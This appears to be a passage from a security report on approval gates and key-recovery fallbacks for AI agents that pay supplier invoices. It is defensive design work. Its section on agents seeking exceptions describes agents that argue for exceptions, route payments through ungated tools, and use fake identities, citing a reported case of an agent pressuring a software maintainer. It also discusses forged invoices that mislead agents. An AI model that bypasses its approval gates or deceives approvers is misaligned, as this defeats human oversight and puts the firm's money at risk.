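The closest equivalent to a fallback route in Microsoft's system is direct assignment. An agent can request access through software, a sponsor can request it on the agent's behalf, or an administrator can assign it directly. The access can include membership of security groups, permissions in other applications and administrative roles. According to Microsoft's guidance, sponsors receive a warning before such an assignment expires, and extending it requires a new approval. The MFA exception on the SEC's X account had no end date.

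An override is only as well protected as the administrator's login, which is what the callers Okta described were trying to obtain. Override requests are also hard to judge in advance, because real and invented emergencies both come with a deadline and a reason why the usual person is unavailable.

### No answer, or an old one

A CIBA request has a time limit, which is two minutes in the specification's example. If the approver does not answer in time, the program gets an error and no access token, so no answer has the same effect as a refusal. That is the right default for a €30,000 payment, but the firm's own software determines what happens next. A finance department that wants to avoid late fees might configure it to release payments that nobody has objected to within a day, and CIBA does not prevent that.

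With a hold period on account recovery, by contrast, the new authenticator takes effect unless the owner objects. If Hanna is away for two weeks and overlooks the warnings, an impostor could become the approver. The gate would still block any payment without approval, but the approval requests would now go to the impostor.

The program can also ask for approval again. Fernandez and colleagues limit how often it may check for an answer, but not how many new requests it may make. They offer an optional defence against unwanted prompts, a secret code that the program must collect from the user for each request and must not store. An agent working overnight has nobody to collect it from. Fernandez and colleagues also expect login providers to exempt programs from the code if they have already established who the user is, for example in step-up authentication, and an approval gate would often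 qualify.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how MCP can put a question to a user in the middle of a task. The user can accept, decline, or dismiss it by, for example, closing the window. The specification suggests asking again later if the user dismisses the question and offering alternatives if they decline. Both are sensible when a tool needs a username, but when the question is whether to pay €30,000, an alternative offered after a refusal may be another way to make the same payment.

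Suppose Hanna mistakenly approves one in every 200 bad requests. If the agent can make a bad request only once, the risk that she approves it is 0.5%. If it can repeat the request 20 times, and each answer is an independent decision, the risk rises to about 9.5%. With a limit of three attempts, it would be about 1.5%. For the related case of requests for wider permission, MCP recommends a retry limit but lets the developer choose the number.

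MCP gives tools two ways to ask the user a question, and they provide very different evidence of approval. In the simpler one, the program running the agent shows the user a form, whose fields may already be filled in, and reports the answer, so the tool has to trust that program. The other sends the user to a web page outside the program, which can require a passkey for approval. MCP requires this second method for passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets. Announcing the July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team explained that a tool no longer needs to keep a connection open while it waits for the user. That should make it easier to wait for an approver who is away, and reduce the temptation to go ahead without approval.

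When a user approves a CIBA request, the login provider may also issue a refresh token, which the program can later exchange for new access tokens. If the provider doesn't limit what those tokens allow, approval of one payment could let the program make others. Auth0 lets developers attach exact details to a request, such as a payee and an amount, but doesn't require them to.

MCP's step-up authorization procedure does not check that the user is still there. When an agent lacks permission for an action, its program requests the new permission together with those it already had. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, attributes this to long-running agents, whose tasks span several systems and may require additional privileges. If the program requested only the new permission, an agent could lose its permission to read invoices when it gained permission to pay them. However, permissions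 tend to accumulate, and a service that treats a permission as approval could let an agent act on consent given hours earlier.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database using permission the user granted three hours earlier. The deletion succeeds because the token is valid and covers it, and MCP has no standard way for the server to check how recently a person logged in. WorkOS sells an approval product, so it has a reason to emphasise this gap. But the protocol's text supports the claim, since RFC 9470 is not among the standards its authorization rules build on.

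WorkOS also warns that the two kinds of step-up are easy to confuse. If a program responds to a stale login by requesting wider permissions, the agent gains permissions because nobody was watching it. RFC 9470 handles login age better, because renewing a token does not change the recorded time of the original login. A payment service that follows it can check that the person last logged in at 9 a.m., even if the program has renewed its token many times since.

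### The same payment by another way

The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. It does not specify how to ask for approval. Two tools that can both pay suppliers may therefore have quite different approval requirements, and if one has none, an agent with access to both can use that one to pay without approval.

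Tools that run on the same computer as the agent fall outside the MCP authorization rules. They take credentials from their surroundings, in practice keys or passwords that somebody has stored on the machine. If a finance computer has a payment program with no approval gate, an agent allowed to run that program can pay without Hanna's approval. For remote tools, the rules require each server to reject tokens issued for a different server, but that doesn't help if the agent properly holds a token for each.

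An agent can also get permissions without anyone considering that agent individually. In Entra, an administrator can create agents from a template, and new agents inherit its permissions without anyone seeing a consent prompt. Under the broader of two settings, agents also automatically inherit permissions added to the template later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short, explicit list of permissions and blocks the inheritance of some powerful ones. Even so, a firm that adds a payment permission to a template because one agent needs it may also be giving it to the other agents created from that template.

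An approval threshold leaves another gap. If Hanna approves payments above €10,000, ten payments of €3,000 move €30,000 without reaching her. That may be innocent, because suppliers do send separate invoices, and it may also be what the firm intended when it set the threshold. A limit on the daily total would catch such payments if they were made on the same day.

Strict controls can also create fallback routes. Microsoft cautions that disabling all agent identities may push teams towards less transparent kinds of account. If an approval step delays every routine payment, an impatient employee may give the agent a shared finance login to get the work done. That login then remains a way around approval for anyone who finds it, including an attacker.

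### An outsider in the approver's place

To steal the firm's money, an outsider has to get a payment request to the approval step and take control of an approver's authenticator. The first is often easy, since companies regularly receive invoices from strangers and the agent's job is to read them. Normally Hanna, the approver, would notice that she doesn't recognise the payee, but after a fraudulent reset the outsider reviews the request in her place and can approve it.

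The records would look faultless, showing that the agent proposed a payment, the rules classed it as sensitive, and Hanna's account approved it with a hardware key and PIN. An investigator would have to compare the approval with the help desk's records to notice that the key had been registered only two hours earlier.

The real Hanna might not notice either. If the help desk replaced her key, she will find out when she next tries to log in. If it added a second phone and the gate sends approval requests there, her own phone stops receiving them. A warning about the new phone would alert her, but without one she could assume there was nothing to approve.

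Hanna's power to release large payments makes her a more valuable target than colleagues with similar jobs. Stand-ins, owners and administrators are targets too. An outsider doesn't have to deceive the best-protected person in that group, and may have more success with a manager who inherited the role without knowing it.

A firm that uses AI for both its help desk and its payments could have one AI system deciding who may approve the other's actions. If the support system has no separate check that it cannot waive, as was the case with Meta's recovery tool for six weeks, a mistaken reset also defeats the approval step for payments. This could happen even if the two systems came from different vendors and each had a sound security review.

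### An agent that seeks an exception

An agent may also try to get around its own approval gate. It can argue for an exception with Hanna, with a stand-in or with an administrator, or reach its goal through an account or tool that has no gate. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

A maintainer decides which changes go into a piece of software, so this person's role was much like an approver's. The case shows that the threat is not purely hypothetical. But one refusal is consistent with almost any success rate, so it doesn't show that agents often do this or that people reliably resist it.

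The fake identities matter because an agent that can pose as several people could in principle approach the help desk as an employee, just as an outsider might. The firm might not recognize the request as coming from an agent, so the desk would need the same proof of identity from every caller. Checks that rely on the caller's knowledge or manner would work no better against an agent than against a person.

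An agent can use an ungated route without deceiving anyone, and perhaps without any real motive. Suppose the firm instructs its agent to settle all invoices by Friday, the gate blocks one, and a second payment tool is available. The agent might try the second tool, as a well-written program might after an ordinary technical failure. Training Hanna to be sceptical doesn't prevent this, because nobody asks her to approve the second attempt. The firm has to know which of the agent's permissions let it make the same payment.

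Listing the fallback routes is in one respect more urgent when guarding against agents than against outsiders. An outsider has to discover that the firm has a second payment tool, while an agent may start with a list of its tools.

### How far the help desk is a guide

The cases and experiments on resets apply directly to the outsider, because he attacks the same help desk in the same way. Only what the reset unlocks is new. The evidence is harder to apply to the agent.

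Some conditions carry over. Hanna has discretion, because she can approve a payment for any reason or none. She often faces urgency, because invoices have due dates. Her means of checking are also weak, especially if she sees only a line of text on a phone. CIBA's optional message is supposed to be short and in plain characters, and the program that wants the approval writes it. A fuller description of the transaction would show her the payee and the amount, but not whether the firm received the goods.

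Hanna has to judge something different from the help-desk worker, who does not know who is calling. A program that makes a CIBA request must prove its identity to the login provider, so if the firm has set this up properly, Hanna can be confident that the request comes from the invoice agent. She cannot tell whether the agent's reasons are true, or whether a forged invoice has misled it. A requester can be who it claims to be and still be wrong, so the experiments on voices and secret questions do not apply to that problem.

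Agents are also easier to watch and stop than callers. Microsoft's logs record their sign-ins, its software flags unusual behaviour such as a sudden rise in activity, and an administrator can disable an agent from a central page. But the software detects unusual behaviour only after it has happened, when an international payment may be hard to recover. An owner can also re-enable a disabled agent, so the owner is another person who could be talked into granting an exception.

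An agent can repeat a refused request more easily than a human caller, at any hour and with different wording each time. But if the agent has a fixed identity, all its refusals go on the same record, whereas a caller can ring back under another name. It is therefore simple to block the agent after three refusals, as long as the count covers all the approvers and all the agent's tools. This also depends on the agent having only one identity to use, as the fake identities in the AI Security Institute's case illustrate.

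Trust is harder to assess. If the invoice agent sends Hanna 2,000 requests a year and one is bad, she could approve everything without looking and be right 99.95% of the time. Help-desk workers face a similar problem because nearly all their callers are honest. But a caller is usually a stranger, while a year of correct invoices is a sensible reason to trust the agent. That record is good evidence that the agent reads ordinary invoices accurately, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle an invoice designed to mislead it, or how it will behave after a model update.

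A strict check is easier to justify for an agent's payments than at the help desk, because refusals do less harm. A help-desk worker who turns away an honest colleague may lose her a day's work, while Hanna can send a payment back for a second look without upsetting anybody. In the earlier example, where each refusal cost €100, the strict help-desk check was worthwhile only if an impostor would do more than €225,000 of damage. If the same error rates applied to payments and each second look cost €5, the threshold would fall to about €11,000, well below the agent's proposed €30,000 payment.

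## Designing the fallback for an approval gate

Approvers lose their keys, so a firm that installs an approval gate also has to decide how a locked-out approver gets back in. Hanna's firm lets its invoice agent pay suppliers up to €10,000 without asking anyone. Hanna approves anything larger with her security key, and Tomas, the finance director, can also do so with his. One morning Hanna finds her key missing, and a €30,000 invoice is due that day.

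An approver who has lost her security key could still approve a payment within minutes by using a second registered key kept in the office safe. The rest of the design is for approvers who have no spare or have lost that too.

### As strong as the gate, or slower and visible

A fallback that requires less proof than the gate weakens the gate. The FIDO Alliance's *Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties* (2019) advises websites that fall back on identity proofing to use a method at least as strong as the one that first set up the account. At Hanna's firm, that means repeating the passport check from her first day. She has to go to the office for it, and it adds little protection if the firm mailed her first key without checking anything.

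If the firm cannot make recovery as strong as the gate, it can accept weaker proof, provided that recovery is slow and the real Hanna is warned in time to object. The delay gives her time to read the warning before a thief can act, but without the warning it would only make him wait. Singapore gives its banks a similar choice when scammers are rapidly draining a large sum from a customer's account. According to *Singapore*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bank must either block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and block or hold the payment for 24 hours.

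Warnings help only if an impostor cannot redirect them. NIST recommends letting users change their notification addresses after an AAL2 login, but an impostor with a newly enrolled key could also log in at that level. The firm should send warnings to the addresses it held before the request and lock those addresses until the wait is over.

### Keeping the agent out of the recovery

The invoice agent should not be able to start Hanna's recovery, choose the channel for it or supply any of the evidence, because a forged invoice or the agent's instruction to pay on time could lead it to seek a reset.

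This rule is a proposal, but it fits official advice. In May, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies published guidance on adopting AI agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and tell them to start with low-risk tasks. An agent that pays suppliers does not need to change employees' logins.

Removing that permission is not enough if the agent can read the recovery messages. An invoice agent usually has access to a finance mailbox, so the agent and anyone who could instruct it could get a code sent there. The firm has to send Hanna's code through a channel that the agent cannot open. The rule has a drawback, because the agent is often the first to find that Hanna isn't answering. To make up for this, the gate can send Tomas a standard notice whenever a request expires.

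An expired request must count as a refusal. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers an approval gate that works this way, although it protects operations such as access to backup data, not supplier payments. In AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires after 24 hours and a missing response counts as a rejection. An approver who has left or who ignores the emails can therefore block legitimate work. To help administrators spot this, AWS sends them a monthly report of teams with inactive approvers, according to its *Team health for Multi-party approval*.

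Administrators can also run test approvals, which AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends every 90 days. Hanna uses her key several times a day and would quickly notice if it were missing. Tomas might approve only twice a year, so a test is much more likely to reveal that he left his key in another city.

### Who carries out the reset

To avoid the confused deputy problem behind the Instagram resets, ordinary software with fixed rules should handle the replacement of Hanna's key. It looks up the phone number she registered at least 30 days earlier, sends a code to that number and refuses the replacement if she cannot return the code. A language model may explain the steps and file the request, but the request contains only the account name.

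The rigid rule inconveniences honest people. If Hanna changed her number last week, she has to visit the office. Other people can also file requests in her name, which would send her unexpected codes. These are a nuisance, so the software should limit the number of requests, but each unexpected code also warns her that somebody is trying to impersonate her.

A second person then confirms that the request is Hanna's. AWS recommends at least two approvals for access to backup data so that no individual can get it alone. AWS also requires the existing team to approve changes to the list of approvers, so an administrator can propose replacing Hanna but can't do it alone. At Hanna's firm the second person needs a reliable way to recognise her but no authority over payments, so the firm can name both Tomas and a personnel officer.

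How much protection this adds depends on how the second person checks. If Tomas were as easy to persuade by phone as the trustees in Schechter and colleagues' experiment, his confirmation would stop only slightly more than half of impostors. Trustees who received a forged email were fooled much less often, and most contacted the account owner by other means. Tomas should go to Hanna's desk or call a number he already has, and never confirm on a call he didn't make.

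He also needs a strong login of his own. Since February 2026, AWS approvers have had to enter a six-digit code from their email with each vote, with a limit of ten minutes and three attempts (AWS, 2026). The code adds a check to the approver's login, but it is weak against an intruder who already reads the approver's mail, so Tomas's security key is better.

### A new key with less authority

Even after these checks, Hanna's new key should not have full authority immediately. *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, from the Singapore bank DBS, describes a wait of at least 12 hours after a customer activates a security token or logs in from a new device. During that time the customer cannot add payees, raise limits, turn off notifications or change contact details. Baker McKenzie confirms that Singapore's rules require such a wait when a customer activates a token.

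Hanna could use her new key to refuse payments and stop the agent immediately, but she could not use it to approve payments above €10,000 until the wait was over. To enforce the wait, the gate needs the key's age. The login message described in the previous section does not include it, but Temoshok and colleagues require services to record the date and time of every binding, so the gate can look it up.

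A twelve-hour wait may be too short for an office. If an impostor enrolled a key at six in the evening, the wait would end at six the next morning, before anyone had read a warning. The firm should choose a period that includes a full working day, so a key enrolled on Friday afternoon would stay restricted until late on Monday.

### The Tuesday invoice under two designs

In a weak design, each step is a convenience that a busy firm might well choose.

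| Time | What happens | Who could be deceived |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent gets no answer from Hanna and asks the AI support assistant to replace her key, because the invoice is due | The assistant, by the agent or by anyone else who writes to it |
| 9:05 | The assistant asks for Hanna's employee number, which the agent has on file | The assistant, since the number does not prove who is asking |
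| 9:10 | The assistant sends an enrolment link to the address in the request | Nobody further; whoever reads that mailbox has the link |
| 9:20 | Someone enrols a key and approves the payment | The gate, which records Hanna's approval |

The payment waits 20 minutes. If Hanna enrolled the key, everyone is pleased with the system. The same process takes longer under the stronger design.

| Time | What happens | Who could be deceived |
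|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Hanna reports the loss with her password, and the system suspends the key | The reporting page, but an impostor could only lock Hanna out |
| 9:10 | She asks for a new key, and the assistant files the request | The assistant, but it can pass on only her name |
| 9:11 | The reset software sends a code to her registered phone and warnings to her other addresses | Her phone company, by a SIM swap |
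| 9:30 | Tomas finds Hanna at her desk and confirms the request with his key | Tomas, if he settles for a phone call |
| 10:00 | Hanna enrols a new key, which cannot approve large payments until 10:00 on Wednesday | Nobody further; if an impostor made the request, Hanna has a day to object |
| 11:00 | Tomas checks the invoice against the order and approves it with his own key | Tomas, by a convincing forged invoice |

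The supplier gets its money on Tuesday after a two-hour wait, because the payment does not depend on Hanna's recovery. If Tomas is on holiday, the personnel officer can confirm Hanna's identity but cannot approve the invoice, so the payment waits 25 hours.

An impostor would now have to take over Hanna's number and deceive the second person, and Hanna would have to overlook the warnings. Pessimistic estimates for the three steps are 78% (Lee and colleagues' SIM swaps on prepaid accounts), 45% (the trustees' phone calls) and 20% (the invented figure from earlier). If the three are independent, he succeeds about 7% of the time. That is still high for someone who could then approve large payments, and the true figure could be higher because warnings sent by text would go to the number he has taken over. An approver's recovery should preferably use a printed recovery code, and the firm should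 send warnings by more than one channel.

Delaying a payment by a day costs little. At an interest rate of 10% a year, paying €30,000 a day late costs about €8, so a one-day wait breaks even if it prevents the loss of one such payment in every 3,650 recoveries. The ratio is the same for an invoice of any size, because the interest and the loss are both proportional to the amount.

In the earlier help-desk example, the lenient check let through about one impostor for every 20,000 completed resets, which would not justify the wait. The voice-clone experiments suggest a rate of about one in 1,300, which would justify it as long as the wait exposed most of the impostors. Approvers are also more attractive targets than the average caller, and an impostor would be unlikely to stop at one invoice.

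### Stopping the agent

Suppose Hanna, still without a working key, sees that the agent has proposed a payment to a supplier she has never heard of. She cannot approve anything, but she must be able to halt the agent. The firm could accept her password for this, or a call from her registered phone. Software outside the agent should then withdraw the agent's permission to pay, so that the stop doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

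Stopping payments can require less proof than approving them, because a mistaken stop only delays payments, while a mistaken approval can lose the money. The rules for lost authenticators are similar. One factor is enough to report a loss, but NIST recommends that a service reactivate a suspended authenticator only after the user has logged in with one that still works.

Banks have made accounts easier to freeze than to unfreeze. OCBC Bank (2022), in Singapore, introduced a switch that lets customers freeze all their accounts and cards at once, by phone or at a cash machine, without involving staff. To do this by phone, the customer needs only an identity number and a card number, according to OCBC Bank's *Suspension of Accounts and Cards*. Only an employee can lift the freeze, after receiving verified instructions.

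The Code of Federal Regulations makes a similar division for offshore oil and gas work in US waters. People who receive a notice to stop work must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger does not exist or has passed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

Google's Remote Lock, which locks a lost Android phone from any web browser, shows that a stop can require too little proof. It originally asked only for the phone number, so anyone who knew the number could lock the phone, as Android Authority's *Android Remote Lock* (2025) points out. In September 2025 Google added an optional security question, which its *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026) says is meant to ensure that only the owner can start a lock. Security questions are poor evidence for recovering an account, but they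 are much more reasonable for locking a phone, since a stranger who guesses the answer gains no access. However, an owner who forgets the answer just after a theft can't lock the phone this way.

False stops also cause disruption. OCBC's freeze blocks incoming salaries, scheduled bills and joint holders' use of a shared account. Hanna's firm gets 2,000 approval requests a year, or about eight per working day, so a false stop lasting a day would delay about eight large payments. If each were for €30,000, the total interest would be about €66. The firm can reduce the disruption by halting only payments and letting the agent continue to read and sort invoices.

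Someone who can repeatedly stop the agent might use the stoppage as an emergency to persuade a help-desk worker to reset a key. The firm should therefore keep restarting the agent separate from key recovery. Tomas can restart the agent with his key, but a halted agent should never be a reason to replace Hanna's.

When OCBC lifts a freeze, future-dated transfers resume. That works for a customer's rent payments, but at Hanna's firm any approval still pending when she stopped the agent should lapse, because one of those payments may be the reason she stopped it.

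### Practice and proposal

Some parts of this design have much stronger evidence than others, and nobody appears to have tested all the parts together on approvals of AI agents' actions.

| Design choice | Nearest existing practice | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, or a visible wait | FIDO Alliance's advice; Singapore's rule on large outflows | Indirect: many trustees in Schechter and colleagues' email test contacted the owner |
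| Agent kept out of recovery | General advice to limit agents' access | None; a proposal |
| No answer means refusal | AWS's gate; CIBA | In use, with no reported test against fraud |
| Fixed software resets, a language model only files requests | Ordinary password-reset software | Meta's breach when the address check failed |
| Second person confirms | AWS's gate; Mandiant's advice | An experiment with friends, not colleagues |
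| Reduced authority for a new key | DBS and other banks under Singapore's rules | In force for banks; untested for approval gates |
| Less proof to stop than to permit | OCBC Bank's switch; offshore work rules | In use, with no reported test |

### Urgent invoices, small firms and shortcuts

If a supplier cuts off deliveries tonight, the firm could lose far more than €8. The design avoids this loss if Tomas, the stand-in, is available, because he can approve the payment without waiting for Hanna's new key. If neither can approve it, the firm has to ask the supplier for another day or accept the loss. An emergency override would avoid that, but an impostor could also use it by claiming an emergency.

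Appointing a new stand-in after the problem appears is too slow. AWS allows 24 hours for the team's vote on a new approver, and up to 48 hours in total if the new approver must also accept an invitation. If too few active approvers remain to hold a vote, AWS's *Troubleshooting* tells the customer to open a support ticket with a statement of the business impact and a new list of approvers, which AWS then reviews. This gate therefore also relies on a help desk as a fallback. A statement of business impact does not show whether the person asking is entitled to access, and *Troubleshooting* does not explain how AWS's reviewers check this.

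A small firm with one owner and a part-time bookkeeper cannot meet AWS's requirement of at least three approvers on a team and at least two approvals. The owner could name an outside accountant who can confirm her identity but cannot approve payments, and use a longer wait to make up for having no second approver. A spare security key kept somewhere else would help her most. None of this replaces an independent second judgment on the payment itself, so a sole owner may do better to keep the agent's payment limit low and make large payments herself through the bank.

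Slow recovery also tempts staff to take shortcuts. Hanna might leave her key and PIN with a colleague when she travels, or a manager might ask suppliers to split their bills into amounts below €10,000. The design reduces this temptation because in the usual case the approver has a spare key and avoids the one-day wait. The temptation remains for an approver who has lost both keys while a supplier is pressing for payment.

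No one can say how often staff would give in either, but the firm can look for signs. More than 70% of calls to OCBC's dedicated fraud line concerned matters such as fee waivers and account balances, so many customers were evidently using it for routine business. Staff at Hanna's firm may likewise use exceptions to get around an inconvenient system, so the firm should count how often they use each one and how many payments fall just below the threshold. If payments between €9,000 and €10,000 become more common after the one-day wait begins, someone is probably splitting invoices.
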